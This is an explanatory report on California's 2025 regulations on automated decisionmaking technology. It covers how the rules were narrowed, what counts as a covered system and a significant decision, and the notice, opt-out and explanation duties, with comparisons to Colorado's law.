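# California's 2025 regulations on automated decisionmaking technology: what they require and when

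## How the rules were made and narrowed

California's regulations on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) apply to companies that let software decide, without human involvement, who gets a job, a loan, a home, a college place or medical treatment. The California Privacy Protection Agency (the Agency, which now also calls itself CalPrivacy) adopted them in July 2025. Companies that use ADMT for these decisions must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the software worked in their case, and often let them opt out. These duties make up Article 11 of the state's privacy regulations, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

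The final rules are much narrower than the ones the Agency formally proposed in November 2024. Business groups said the proposal went beyond what the law allowed, and unions and privacy groups said the cuts left most people unprotected.

### The statute and who it binds

The regulations implement the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which the Legislature passed in 2018. In November 2020, voters rewrote much of the law through Proposition 24, a ballot initiative that also created the Agency and its five-member board. The Agency must write rules on access and opt-out rights for businesses' use of automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling, under an instruction quoted in *FSOR Appendix B*, a volume of its replies to public comments. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as health or performance at work. The access rules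 must require businesses to give people meaningful information about the logic of a decision and a description of its likely outcome for them. The statute does not define automated decisionmaking technology, and this omission led to much of the later dispute.

The CCPA binds a "business", which in most cases means a for-profit company that operates in California, handles residents' personal information and meets at least one of three tests:

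- It had gross revenue above $26,625,000 in the previous calendar year. (The original figure was $25 million. The Agency adjusts it for inflation in January of odd-numbered years, so the next change is due in January 2027, the month the ADMT duties begin.)
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households a year. "Sharing" here means passing information on for advertising that follows people from one company's site to another's.
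- It earns at least half of its annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The definition excludes government bodies and most nonprofits, though it can include a nonprofit that is under common control with a business, shares its branding, and receives consumer data from it. A county office that used an algorithm to allocate housing would have no obligations under Article 11.

"Consumer" is a misleading word here because it means any California resident, including employees, job applicants and independent contractors, whether or not the person has ever bought anything from the company. Unions took a strong interest in the privacy rule because it covered workers.

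### From first comments to approval

The Agency's official rulemaking record, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, opens with a call for preliminary comments that ran from 10 February to 27 March 2023. A first draft of the ADMT rules followed in November 2023. In May 2024, still before formal rulemaking began, the Agency held three public sessions on its drafts, including one in Los Angeles and one in Fresno.

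The formal stage began on 22 November 2024, when the Agency published its proposal. California gives an agency one year from its notice to finish the rules, after which it has to start again. The proposal also included rules on cybersecurity audits, insurance companies and risk assessments (written comparisons of the privacy risks of using personal information with the benefits). After the Los Angeles wildfires, the Agency extended the comment period to 19 February 2025. At its April meeting, the board told staff to revise the proposals in response to the comments, according to MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans* (2025).

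The revision came out on 9 May. In its *Notice of Modifications to Text of Proposed Regulations* (2025), the Agency gave the public until 2 June to comment and added eight documents to the record. Two of them, Colorado's privacy rules and the California Civil Rights Council's draft rules on automated systems in employment, show where the Agency was looking for models. About 70 commenters sent some 575 pages, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings. The Agency decided to make no further substantive changes, and the board adopted the regulations 5–0 on 24 July 2025.

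The package then went to the Office of Administrative Law (OAL), the state office that must approve an agency's regulations before they take effect. OAL checks that the agency followed the required procedure, including answering the comments it received, and that the text meets six standards in the Government Code. The rules must be necessary, clear, consistent with existing law and within the agency's authority. They must also identify the statute they implement and avoid needless duplication of other law. OAL does not judge whether the policy is wise.

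The California Office of Administrative Law (OAL) received the package on 8 August and approved it on 22 September, the last of the 30 working days it had. The Agency announced the approval the next day in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*. Authority is one of the six standards, so OAL must have accepted that the Agency had the authority to make the rules. But OAL's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) describes the rules in one sentence and gives no reasons, and anyone can still ask a court to strike down a regulation that OAL has approved.

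### What the Agency took out

The differences are easiest to see by setting the Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) beside the text that OAL approved.

| | Proposal of November 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology that counts as ADMT | Executes a decision, replaces human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitates" it | Replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking |
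| Uses that trigger Article 11 | Significant decisions, extensive profiling, training of ADMT | Significant decisions only |
| Behavioral advertising | A form of extensive profiling, with an opt-out in all circumstances | No Article 11 duties; advertising is expressly not a significant decision |
| Systematic observation of workers, students or people in public places | A form of extensive profiling | No Article 11 duties unless it leads to a significant decision |
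| Fields of significant decisions | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare, plus insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare |
| Artificial intelligence | Defined, and named in several provisions | No mention |

The change in the first row probably matters most. Under the proposal, technology "substantially facilitated" a human decision if a person used its output as a key factor. The Agency's example was a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor in a significant decision. So a recruiter who ranked applicants by a software score and picked from the top of the list would have been using ADMT. Under the final text, the same recruiter is outside the rules, provided they understand the score, weigh it with other relevant information and have the power to decide otherwise.

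The proposal covered some uses of spreadsheets. If a company used a spreadsheet to run a regression on its best managers' data and find their common traits, then looked for those traits among junior staff to choose whom to promote, the spreadsheet was ADMT. A spreadsheet that a manager used to add up colleagues' evaluation scores was not. The final text omits both examples but partly keeps the principle, exempting everyday tools only if they do not replace human decisionmaking.

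Dropping extensive profiling removed duties that did not depend on a business making a decision about anyone. A store that tracked shoppers around a mall, or an employer that systematically monitored staff, would have had to give people notice and, subject to exceptions, an opt-out, even if nothing further happened to them. For behavioral advertising, the opt-out would have had no exceptions. The proposed definition covered ads based on what people did within a company's own sites and apps, which the CCPA's existing opt-out from sale and sharing does not cover, so consumers would have gained a new right to opt out of a very common business practice.

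The proposal would also have given people an unconditional right to opt out of having their personal information used to train ADMT that could make significant decisions, identify individuals, profile them by their physical traits or generate deepfakes. Article 11 no longer covers training. Another part of the regulations still requires businesses to carry out a risk assessment for some of these kinds of training, defined more narrowly, but gives individuals no right to opt out.

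One commenter feared that deleting "artificial intelligence" from the rules would let companies claim that their systems were AI and therefore exempt. The Agency answered that the definition of ADMT covers any technology that handles personal information and takes over a decision from a human by computation, so a system built on AI counts whether or not the rules use the term. The text seems to support the Agency's reading.

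The California Privacy Protection Agency gave the same reason for nearly all these cuts. Its official explanation of the final text, the *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), repeatedly states that the Agency wanted to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". The Agency also cited consistency with other jurisdictions, naming Colorado and the European Union, and said it might revisit the definitions of ADMT and significant decision in later rulemaking.

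### The fight over authority

The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members account for about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs, made the fullest case against the proposal. CalChamber's *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a comment letter of 18 February, argued that the Agency was turning a privacy statute into general AI regulation. Proposition 24 never mentions artificial intelligence. The Legislature had been debating its own bills on automated decisions, and parts of the Agency's proposal resembled bills that had failed there or that the governor had vetoed. The Chamber objected to five unelected board members adopting by regulation measures that elected officials had rejected.

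The Chamber also made two arguments from the wording of the statute. In one, about the phrase "automated decisionmaking", it argued that software that only supports a decision does not make one, and that a decision a human can overturn is not automated. The latter claim is too broad, because almost any company could overturn almost any decision its software makes, and very little would then count as automated.

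The Chamber also argued that voters had only told the Agency to work out how the CCPA's existing opt-outs (from the sale or sharing of personal information, and from some uses of sensitive information) apply when a business uses ADMT, and had not created a right to opt out of ADMT itself. If that is correct, even the final rules go too far. The Agency replied that the statute directs it to write rules on access and opt-out rights for ADMT, that the statute does not limit those rules to "solely" automated decisions, and that a separate provision lets it adopt any further regulations needed to carry out the CCPA's purposes.

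The wording supports the Agency's position on access, because the voters asked for information about the logic of a decision and its likely outcome, which none of the CCPA's older rights provides. It supports the Agency less clearly on the opt-out, because "access and opt-out rights with respect to" a technology could mean new rights or old ones, and a court would have to decide which.

Eighteen members of the California Legislature (2025) sided with the Chamber, telling the board in a 19 February letter that it had no authority to regulate any AI under Proposition 24 or any other law. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) reported that the lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, later confirmed that the Chamber had drafted the letter, which makes it weaker evidence of what lawmakers themselves thought. The Chamber declined to say whether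 it had played a role.

Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board on 23 April, which KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* called unusual. He warned that the rules "could create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs" and said the Agency could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". Tom Kemp, the Agency's executive director, answered that the board and staff were still refining the draft. Jake Snow, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, said that the letter repeated industry talking points and that the Agency had broad authority.

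It is hard to say how much the letter itself influenced the Agency. The board had ordered revisions about three weeks before it arrived, but Newsom wrote that his office had been raising the same concerns with Agency staff for a year. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped draft Proposition 24, had also complained in November 2024 about how far the ADMT provisions reached. In April 2025 he said that pressing ahead aggressively could bring industry lawsuits meant to overwhelm the Agency's small staff with paperwork.

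By May the Chamber had most of what it had asked for in February. The revised text limited the opt-out to significant decisions made without human involvement, removed the advertising and training provisions, and deleted every reference to AI. The Agency kept the pre-use notice, which the Chamber had wanted removed, and a freestanding right to opt out. It also maintained that its ADMT definition was within its authority "both as proposed and revised", which leaves it free to argue for a wider one later. After the July vote, CalChamber (2025) still said the regulations were "primed to cause significant harm to the state's already-struggling economy".

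### The objections from labor and privacy groups

Some forty unions, worker centers and civil liberties groups responded to the May text in a joint letter, EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity* (2025). They wrote that the Agency had adopted none of their January recommendations and that each draft had conceded more to business.

Their main objection was to the new definition of ADMT, which lets an employer decide for itself whether its software "substantially replaces" human judgment. If the employer concludes that a manager is involved enough, it owes no notice, so workers never learn that the tool exists, and neither they nor the Agency can dispute that conclusion. The coalition called this a "self-regulation regime". Other commenters cited research showing that people over-rely on automated recommendations. They also said companies had avoided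 New York City's law on automated hiring tools by keeping a human minimally involved.

The Agency answered that a business cannot exempt itself by certifying that it is not covered, because using ADMT as the rules define it without complying would violate the CCPA. It added that a reviewer has to analyze the software's output, which takes time and resources, so a token sign-off would not count as human involvement. This is a fair statement of what the law requires, but it does not really address the coalition's concern about how anyone would discover a violation. A company that wrongly judges itself exempt sends no notice, so the people best placed to complain do not know they have grounds to. The Agency can investigate, but it needs some reason to do so.

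Consumer Reports (2025) was more measured, welcoming a clarification that businesses must disclose the outcome of a significant decision to people who ask for it, but calling the rules' narrower scope disappointing. It also insisted that the rules were well within the Agency's authority, so in its view the law had not forced the Agency to narrow them.

### What the Agency expected the rules to cost

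The Chamber had also complained that the Agency drastically underestimated the cost to business. The Agency estimated direct costs over ten years at $9.725 billion for the November 2024 package and, according to the Final Statement of Reasons, $4.835 billion for the final version.

The Agency attributed $447.7 million, or 9% of the new total, to the ADMT rules. Cybersecurity audits account for 71%, risk assessments for 13% and updates to older regulations for 7%. The statement does not break down the earlier total this way, so it does not show how much the ADMT cuts alone saved.

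The halving of the estimate also overstates how much the Agency relaxed its demands. Some of the fall came from a change in how the Agency calculated cybersecurity audit hours, not from the removal of any duty. The Agency had previously applied a 30% reduction in those hours to only some firms. It extended the reduction to every firm, reasoning that existing law already requires all businesses to maintain reasonable security, so all of them should be following some cybersecurity framework.

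For ADMT, the Agency assumed that 10% of the businesses subject to the CCPA, or 5,233 firms, would have to comply. Spread evenly among them, $447.7 million comes to about $85,600 per firm over the decade. The 10% figure is uncertain because the Agency cites no survey, only its own "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use ADMT. If many firms add a human reviewer to stay outside the definition, fewer will have to comply.

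The same 10% doesn't prove, as the labor coalition said it did, that fewer than one in ten workers at these businesses would have any protection. Large employers may well be more likely than small ones to automate decisions about staff, in which case a tenth of the firms could employ far more than a tenth of the workers.

The Agency's estimate of benefits doesn't help in judging the ADMT rules. The Agency put the benefits of the whole package at $282 billion over ten years, all of it money businesses would save through less cybercrime, which it credited to the audits and risk assessments. It put no dollar value on people's ability to refuse an automated decision or find out how one was made.

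## Which systems and decisions are covered

Article 11 applies when a business uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) to make a significant decision about a consumer. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the official text, defines ADMT in section 7001(e) and significant decisions in section 7001(ddd). If either the technology or the decision falls outside its definition, the notice, opt-out and access duties do not apply. For example, a manager who fires someone after properly weighing a software report has made a significant decision without using ADMT. The Agency's guess that one in ten businesses will have to comply with the ADMT rules depends on how these two definitions work in practice.

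### Is the technology ADMT?

ADMT is any technology, however simple, that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking. A fixed formula that turns down every applicant with less than two years' experience can be ADMT, just as a neural network can. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* refers to "major artificial intelligence (AI)-based decisions", which could mislead a company whose software involves no AI.

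Technology "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they meet all three of these conditions:

1. They know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
2. They review and analyze the output, together with any other information that is relevant to making or changing the decision.
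3. They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Businesses objected most to the second condition. Some said that reviewing all "relevant" information might be impossible and asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to write "necessary" instead. They also wanted the rule to require only that a reviewer be able to analyze outputs when appropriate, not look at each result. The Agency refused both changes in Appendix B to its Final Statement of Reasons, though it said that a reviewer need not analyze "all" information. The second refusal may matter more because the definition is about making "a decision", so a company that checks a sample of its software's rejections has probably involved a human only in the sampled decisions.

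The regulations also exclude some everyday tools from the definition of ADMT, provided they do not replace human decisionmaking. The list includes spreadsheets, databases, calculators and spellcheckers, security tools such as firewalls and spam filters, and basic website and network functions such as hosting, caching and data storage. For example, a spreadsheet that a manager consults about bonuses is excluded, but it would count as ADMT if its formula set the bonuses and nobody reviewed the result.

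The proviso refers to tools that "replace" human decisionmaking but omits "substantially replace". A company might therefore argue that its spreadsheet stays exempt as long as a clerk passes along the results, even without reading them. But the California Privacy Protection Agency wrote in the Final Statement of Reasons that businesses cannot avoid Article 11 by configuring the listed tools to make significant decisions without human involvement. The regulations define substantial replacement as making decisions without human involvement, so the argument looks weak.

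Some commenters also wanted "search term software" on the list so that recruiters could narrow a pool of applicants by keyword. The Agency declined because it was unclear what the term would include, and because a business could use a keyword search to make a significant decision with no human involved. It similarly said that AI agents that automate routine business functions are subject to the rules if a business uses them as ADMT for a significant decision.

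### Is the decision significant?

A decision is significant if it results in the provision or denial of something in one of five fields.

- Financial or lending services are credit and loans, the transfer or exchange of funds, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing and installment payment plans.
- Housing is any building, or part of one, that serves or is meant to serve as a home, residence or sleeping place, for permanent or temporary occupancy.
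- Education enrollment or opportunities are admission to academic or vocational programs, credentials such as degrees and certificates, and suspension and expulsion.
- Employment or independent contracting opportunities or compensation are hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination, the assignment of work to employees, and pay, including bonuses and other benefits.
- Healthcare services are services related to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease or impairment, or to assessing or caring for a person's health.

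The lists of education and employment decisions are exhaustive, because the Agency changed "includes" to "means" in both. An automated mark on one essay is therefore probably not a significant decision. An automated exam assessment that determines whether a student gets a diploma is a significant decision, and the regulations use it as an example. Few students may benefit, though, since the CCPA does not bind public universities or most nonprofit colleges.

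The regulations set no minimum level of importance for decisions within a covered field. Business commenters warned that the definition could cover the scheduling of gym sessions, gift cards for staff and the routing of calls to call-center workers. They asked the Agency to limit it to decisions with a material, legal or similarly significant effect. The Agency refused, saying that its healthcare definition did not cover low-risk activities and that assigning work to employees had important consequences for them. Gym scheduling is probably not covered. Call routing is harder to exclude, at least where the software uses information about individual employees to decide who gets which call.

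Commenters complained that gig platforms such as Uber, DoorDash and Instacart assign tasks by algorithm as a normal part of their business. The final text covers the assignment of work only for employees, but it covers pay for independent contractors as well. If a delivery driver is an independent contractor, the definition includes software that sets the payment for an order but not software that decides whether the driver gets the order.

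Decisions about insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and services, and advertising do not count as significant decisions. Article 11 can still apply to an insurer as an employer, because the CCPA covers personal information an insurer holds that the state's Insurance Code does not govern. The regulations give data about employees and job applicants as an example.

Under the housing definition, software does not make a significant decision if it provides or denies housing based solely on whether the place is vacant or whether payment went through. This exclusion presumably keeps ordinary online booking out of the rules, since "sleeping place" and "temporary occupancy" seem broad enough to include hotel rooms and vacation rentals. It would not cover a rental site that automatically refused guests because of a risk score.

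Commenters also asked for an exclusion for detecting fraud and security threats, and the Agency again refused. If a payment company's software blocks a transfer as suspicious, the company could be denying a financial service. In that case, it would have to comply unless the CCPA exempts the data involved.

### The data exemptions

That last condition excludes much of what the definition appears to cover in lending and healthcare. The CCPA has exemptions for information that other privacy laws govern, and they also apply to the regulations. The 2024 draft referred to these exemptions in its definition of a significant decision, but the Agency deleted the references as unnecessary, so someone who reads only section 7001(ddd) would not know about them.

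For lending, the main exemption is for personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. The Act covers information that financial institutions hold about people who seek loans or accounts for personal, family or household purposes. An automated refusal of an ordinary mortgage or credit card will therefore usually involve exempt data, even though the Agency's definition of financial services includes extending credit. The Act does not protect information about people borrowing for business purposes, so a sole proprietor could still have rights under Article 11 if software rejects their application for a business loan.

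The CCPA also exempts many uses of information under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit and background reports. Landlords and employers buy these reports too, so the exemption matters beyond lending. For example, a landlord whose software rejects applicants based on a screening report may be able to rely on the exemption.

The CCPA exempts patient information covered by the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and medical information covered by California's confidentiality law. A hospital chain that used software to decide which patients saw a specialist would be using data that is almost entirely exempt. The regulations' coverage of healthcare decisions probably matters most for companies outside those laws, such as some wellness services.

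These exemptions mostly depend on the type of data rather than the type of company, so a bank or a hospital company that qualifies as a business still has to comply when it automates hiring. It is less clear how the regulations apply when software combines exempt and non-exempt information in one decision. Commenters asked the Agency to clarify how the financial exemption would work, and the Agency replied that the statute was reasonably clear.

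### A hiring tool in three settings

The definitions probably have the most practical effect in employment. Suppose a company's software reads job applications and scores each applicant. Hiring is a significant decision, so the software is covered if it is ADMT, which depends on how the company uses the score.

| Condition for human involvement | (a) Software automatically rejects low scorers | (b) Recruiter approves the list unread | (c) Recruiter reads each file and can overrule the score |
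|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how to interpret and use the score | No reviewer | Possibly | Yes, if they understand what it measures |
| Analyzes the score and other relevant information | No reviewer | No | Yes |
| Has authority to change the decision based on that analysis | No reviewer | On paper, but there is no analysis to act on | Yes |
| Is the tool ADMT? | Yes | Yes | No |

In case (a), having a human interview everyone who passes doesn't exempt the company, because no person decided to reject the other applicants. The company must give notice before it uses the tool, when it can't yet know who will score badly, so it would have to notify everyone who applies.

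The tool in case (b) is still ADMT even if the recruiter is an expert on the software with full power to reject its list, because the second condition requires actual analysis. A company's notice must explain how it uses the software's output to make the decision. In an example in the regulations, this explanation may include the role of a human who takes part without meeting the standard for human involvement.

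Case (c) is outside Article 11 only if the recruiter also knows what the score means. A recruiter who reads every file but doesn't know whether a 62 reflects skills, experience or similarity to current staff would fail the first condition, and the company would be using ADMT.

A common practice falls between these cases. A recruiter sorts 1,000 applicants by score, carefully reads the top 50 files and hires from among them, without explicitly rejecting or even considering the other 950. The regulations give no example like this. The tool probably counts as ADMT for those 950 people, since the score alone determined that they would not get the job. An employer could argue that the recruiter made one decision, about whom to hire, and analyzed plenty of information in making it.

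### Is a nominal reviewer enough?

The labor coalition feared that companies would escape the rules by putting a person at the end of an automated process. Under the final text, a token sign-off isn't enough to avoid the rules, as case (b) shows.

Some commenters raised concerns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They told the Agency that human oversight had not prevented biased outcomes in the past, and that the people overseeing new systems often lack the expertise to audit them. They proposed requiring that a reviewer have "sufficient authority, resources, and time" and a thorough description from the developer of how the technology reaches its decisions. The Agency thought the duty to analyze the output already covered time and resources. It responded to the concern about bias by citing existing anti-discrimination laws and the risk assessments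 that businesses must carry out.

The answer on time is reasonable but incomplete, because the regulations set no minimum review time and no rate at which reviewers should overrule the software. A recruiter who spends 20 seconds on each file and never departs from the score might or might not be analyzing it. The Agency called its definition a "performance-based standard", so it would presumably have to look at how the reviewer worked.

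Automation bias is harder to deal with because it can affect people who are doing the job properly. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people and a simulated AI system that recommended job candidates. Each participant chose the best set of candidates for one of 16 occupations, either without AI help or with recommendations that had differing degrees of racial bias, the researchers explained in a Brookings article. The résumés came from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

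Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they used no AI or a neutral one. When the AI moderately favored one group, participants' choices shifted to match. When the AI was severely biased, they picked its preferred candidates about 90% of the time. According to HR Dive, lead author Kyra Wilson said people were willing to go along with the bias unless it was obvious.

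These participants had information about the candidates and were free to disagree with the AI. Company employees working this way could well meet the second and third conditions, and the first if they had some training in the tool. Article 11 would then not cover the tool, even though almost all of its bias carried over into the final choice.

The candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one, and participants had little reason to reject its recommendations. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how often reviewers would accept a plainly bad recommendation, and recruiters who answer for the people they hire may be more careful. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a human reviewer can meet something close to California's standard and change very little.

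How much this matters depends on how many employers use human reviewers. HRD cites a survey in which 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. If that holds in California and the reviews are genuine, most AI hiring tools there are already outside the definition. However, the figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many of the reviews resemble case (c) rather than case (b).

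### How Colorado draws the line

Colorado treats human reviewers differently. On 14 May 2026, its governor signed a law on automated decisions that replaces the state's earlier AI act. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's compliance deadline, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

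Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines ADMT as technology whose output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. That phrase alone would cover almost any business software, but the law's duties apply only where the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. All three versions of the hiring tool would probably meet this test. In case (c), the recruiter's careful reading means California's rules don't apply to the company, but Colorado's still do if the score has some real effect on who gets the job.

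In Colorado, a person can ask for human review after a bad outcome, and the company must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The standard for that review is more demanding than California's test for human involvement. The reviewer must have training, consider the available primary evidence and know the main factors behind the output and its limitations. They must also "not default to the system output", a requirement that is aimed at automation bias and has no equivalent in California's definition.

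Like California, Colorado covers education, employment, housing, finance and healthcare, but it also covers insurance and essential government services and public benefits. Its employment provisions are narrower, applying only to work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. They therefore leave out independent contractors, whose pay California covers. Colorado also excludes several uses that business groups unsuccessfully asked the Agency to exclude, including fraud prevention and low-stakes matters such as routine scheduling and workflow management.

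California exempts most consumer lending data from its rules. Colorado's law covers lenders but lets them meet its notice requirements with the notices they already send under federal credit law, provided those contain what Colorado requires. Colorado's law also makes special accommodations for insurers and HIPAA-covered healthcare entities, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

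## What people must be told and what they can demand

Sections 7220 to 7222 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations set out the requirements for the notice, the opt-out and the explanation on request. The exceptions remove only the opt-out requirement, so a company that doesn't have to offer an opt-out must still send the notice and provide an explanation on request.

### The pre-use notice

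A business must give people the notice no later than when it collects the information it plans to process with the ADMT. If it already holds the information for another purpose, it must give notice before the ADMT processes it. For example, an employer that already keeps sales records and now wants software to set bonuses from them would have to tell its staff first.

The notice must be prominent, in plain language and readable on a small screen. It must be accessible to people with disabilities and available in the languages the business ordinarily uses for contracts and similar documents in California. The business must deliver the notice the same way it mainly deals with the person, so a company that hires through an app probably can't rely on a poster in its lobby. The business may combine this notice with the one the CCPA already requires when it collects personal information, as long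 as the combined notice includes everything required.

The notice must include:

- The specific purpose of the ADMT. "To make a significant decision" is too generic, because it doesn't tell people which decision.
- The right to opt out and how to use it. A business that relies on the human appeal exception must explain how to appeal instead, and one that relies on another exception must identify it.
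- The right to ask for an explanation (the regulations call this a request to access ADMT) and how to make the request.
- A statement that the business may not retaliate against people for using their CCPA rights.
- How the ADMT processes personal information to make the decision, including the categories of information that affect its output.
- The type of output, such as a score, and how the business uses it. This may include whether the output is the only factor.
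- How the business will make the decision for people who opt out, unless an exception applies.

The last three items can go behind a link. One notice can cover several tools or decisions, and an employer that uses the same software every week to assign work doesn't have to send a new notice each time.

Business commenters complained that a notice with at least seven explanations would be too long for people to read. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that people need the information to use their rights and that businesses can combine notices. Some commenters also wanted to drop the notice requirement where an exception removes the right to opt out. The Agency refused. Its refusal matters most in hiring, where the notice may be the only way an applicant learns that an employer will use software to evaluate them.

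### Opting out

A business must offer at least two ways to opt out, and at least one must match how it mainly deals with the person. If it deals with people online, it must provide an interactive form through a link in the pre-use notice, and the link's title must state what the person is opting out of. The other method could be a toll-free number, an email address or a paper form. A cookie banner alone is not enough, because cookies concern the collection of information and not necessarily its use in ADMT.

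The business can't require people to create an account or verify their identity to opt out, though it may ask for the information it needs to find their records. It may let people opt out of specific uses of ADMT only if it also offers a single option to opt out of all of them. It must give people a way to confirm that it has processed their request, and it generally has to wait 12 months before asking someone who opted out to consent to the same ADMT. It may reject a request it reasonably believes is fraudulent, but it must document that belief and tell the person why it rejected the request.

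If a person opts out before the ADMT has started processing their information, the business must not start. If processing has already started, the business must stop it as soon as feasible and within 15 business days. It must also tell its service providers, and anyone else to whom it gave the information for that ADMT, to stop within the same period.

Section 7221 doesn't require a business to reconsider a decision it has already made. The November 2024 proposal would at least have barred businesses from using or keeping information that the ADMT had already processed. The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted that restriction as unnecessary, reasoning that a business that stops processing the information already can't use or keep it. Without it, a business could easily read the final text as allowing it to do so.

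### When a business can refuse an opt-out

The final text has three exceptions.

| Exception | Decisions it covers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Human appeal | Any significant decision | People can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision |
| Admission, acceptance and hiring | Entry to academic or vocational programs; hiring | The business uses the ADMT solely to assess ability to perform in the job or program, and the ADMT works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate |
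| Work allocation and compensation | Assigning work to employees; pay, bonuses and other benefits | The business uses the ADMT solely for these decisions, and the ADMT works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate |

Under the human appeal exception, the reviewer must meet much the same standard as for human involvement and must also consider whatever the person submits in support of the appeal. The business must explain clearly how to appeal and keep the process easy, with minimal steps. Unlike an opt-out, an appeal requires the business to verify the person's identity. Article 11 doesn't suspend the original decision during the appeal or require the reviewer to give reasons.

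The Agency explained that this exception is for businesses that can't involve a human when they make the decision but can provide one afterward. It justified the hiring exception on grounds of feasibility, citing same-day jobs as an example. It refused to extend that exception to firing because a business is unlikely to make so many termination decisions in one day that an opt-out becomes unworkable. The same reasoning seems to support a narrower hiring exception, since many employers take weeks to fill a job.

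The proposal had set stricter conditions for using the exception in hiring and work decisions. The use of ADMT had to be necessary, and the business had to have evaluated the tool for accuracy and discrimination and put policies, procedures and training in place. Under the final text, the tool only has to work and not unlawfully discriminate, and Article 11 no longer requires an employer to test it before claiming the exception. In one respect this is tougher on businesses, because they lose the exception if the tool turns out to discriminate, even if they tested it carefully. Some businesses asked for a standard of reasonable steps instead, but the Agency refused.

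The final text has no exception for security, fraud prevention and safety, though some summaries still list it as a fourth exception. It was in the November 2024 proposal, and eight comments asked for it back. The California Privacy Protection Agency answered that the exception was no longer necessary and had only ever been meant for certain kinds of profiling that Article 11 no longer covers. A business whose fraud software makes significant decisions therefore has to offer an opt-out or an appeal. The confusion may come from a separate rule that lets businesses leave some security and fraud information out of their notices and explanations.

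### Asking how the decision was made

Anyone about whom a business has used ADMT to make a significant decision can ask for an explanation, whether or not the decision went against them. The business must explain in plain language:

- The specific purpose for which it used the ADMT. "To improve our services" is not an acceptable answer.
- The logic of the ADMT, in enough detail for the person to understand how it processed their information to produce an output about them.
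- The outcome, including how the business used the output to reach it. If the business plans to use the same output for another significant decision about the person, it must explain that too.

The business must also repeat that it is not allowed to retaliate, and tell the person how to use their other CCPA rights. If it used the ADMT on someone more than four times in 12 months, as could easily happen with shift-scheduling software, it may summarize the outputs and the parameters behind them.

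The business must verify the person's identity before it discloses any of this information, and must tell the person if it can't. Under section 7021, the business has 10 business days to confirm that it received the request and 45 calendar days to respond. It can take up to 45 more days if necessary, but must notify the person and explain the delay. Time spent on verification counts toward the 45 days. The same deadlines apply to appeals.

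In EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking*, the unions and civil liberties groups objected that an employer no longer has to reveal the output behind a decision, which they said made the right of access "a hollow promise". They are right that this disclosure is optional, because an explanation of the logic "may include" the parameters and the person's specific output. Still, it would often be hard to explain how software produced an output about someone without revealing it. Business commenters, who thought the new right went too far, said people can already use older CCPA rights to obtain ADMT outputs containing their personal information. If so, a worker whose employer withholds a score could request it under those rights.

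A business may also omit trade secrets from its explanation of the logic and outcome, and from the part of the pre-use notice about how the ADMT works. It may likewise omit information that would compromise its ability to deal with security incidents, resist fraud and other illegal acts, or keep people physically safe. *Comments of Consumer Reports* (Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman, 2025) warned that the trade secret exemption could defeat the purpose of both disclosures. It argued that the notice has to include only basic facts, such as what information a hiring tool uses, which the tool's developer would have to tell any client anyway.

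The Agency replied that businesses must still provide the required explanations and may omit only trade secrets. It refused to extend the exemption to all confidential business information. On that reading, a company could hide the exact weights in its formula but not the fact that it scores people on their job history. A business that denies part of a request because of a CCPA exception must explain why and supply the rest. It is less clear whether a business must say that it left out a trade secret. If it doesn't have to, overuse of the exemption would be hard to spot.

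People also have to remember that they can ask for an explanation. The November 2024 proposal would have required businesses to notify people after an adverse decision and remind them of this right. The Agency dropped the requirement to simplify implementation, adding that people would still learn of their rights from the pre-use notice. Because a business that complies will have told workers about the ADMT beforehand, the coalition overstated the problem when it complained that they would have to "magically divine" that ADMT was behind a decision. But as Gedye and colleagues noted, the reminder would have reached people when they were most interested in using the right. A job applicant may have read the pre-use notice weeks before being rejected, or may not have read it at all.

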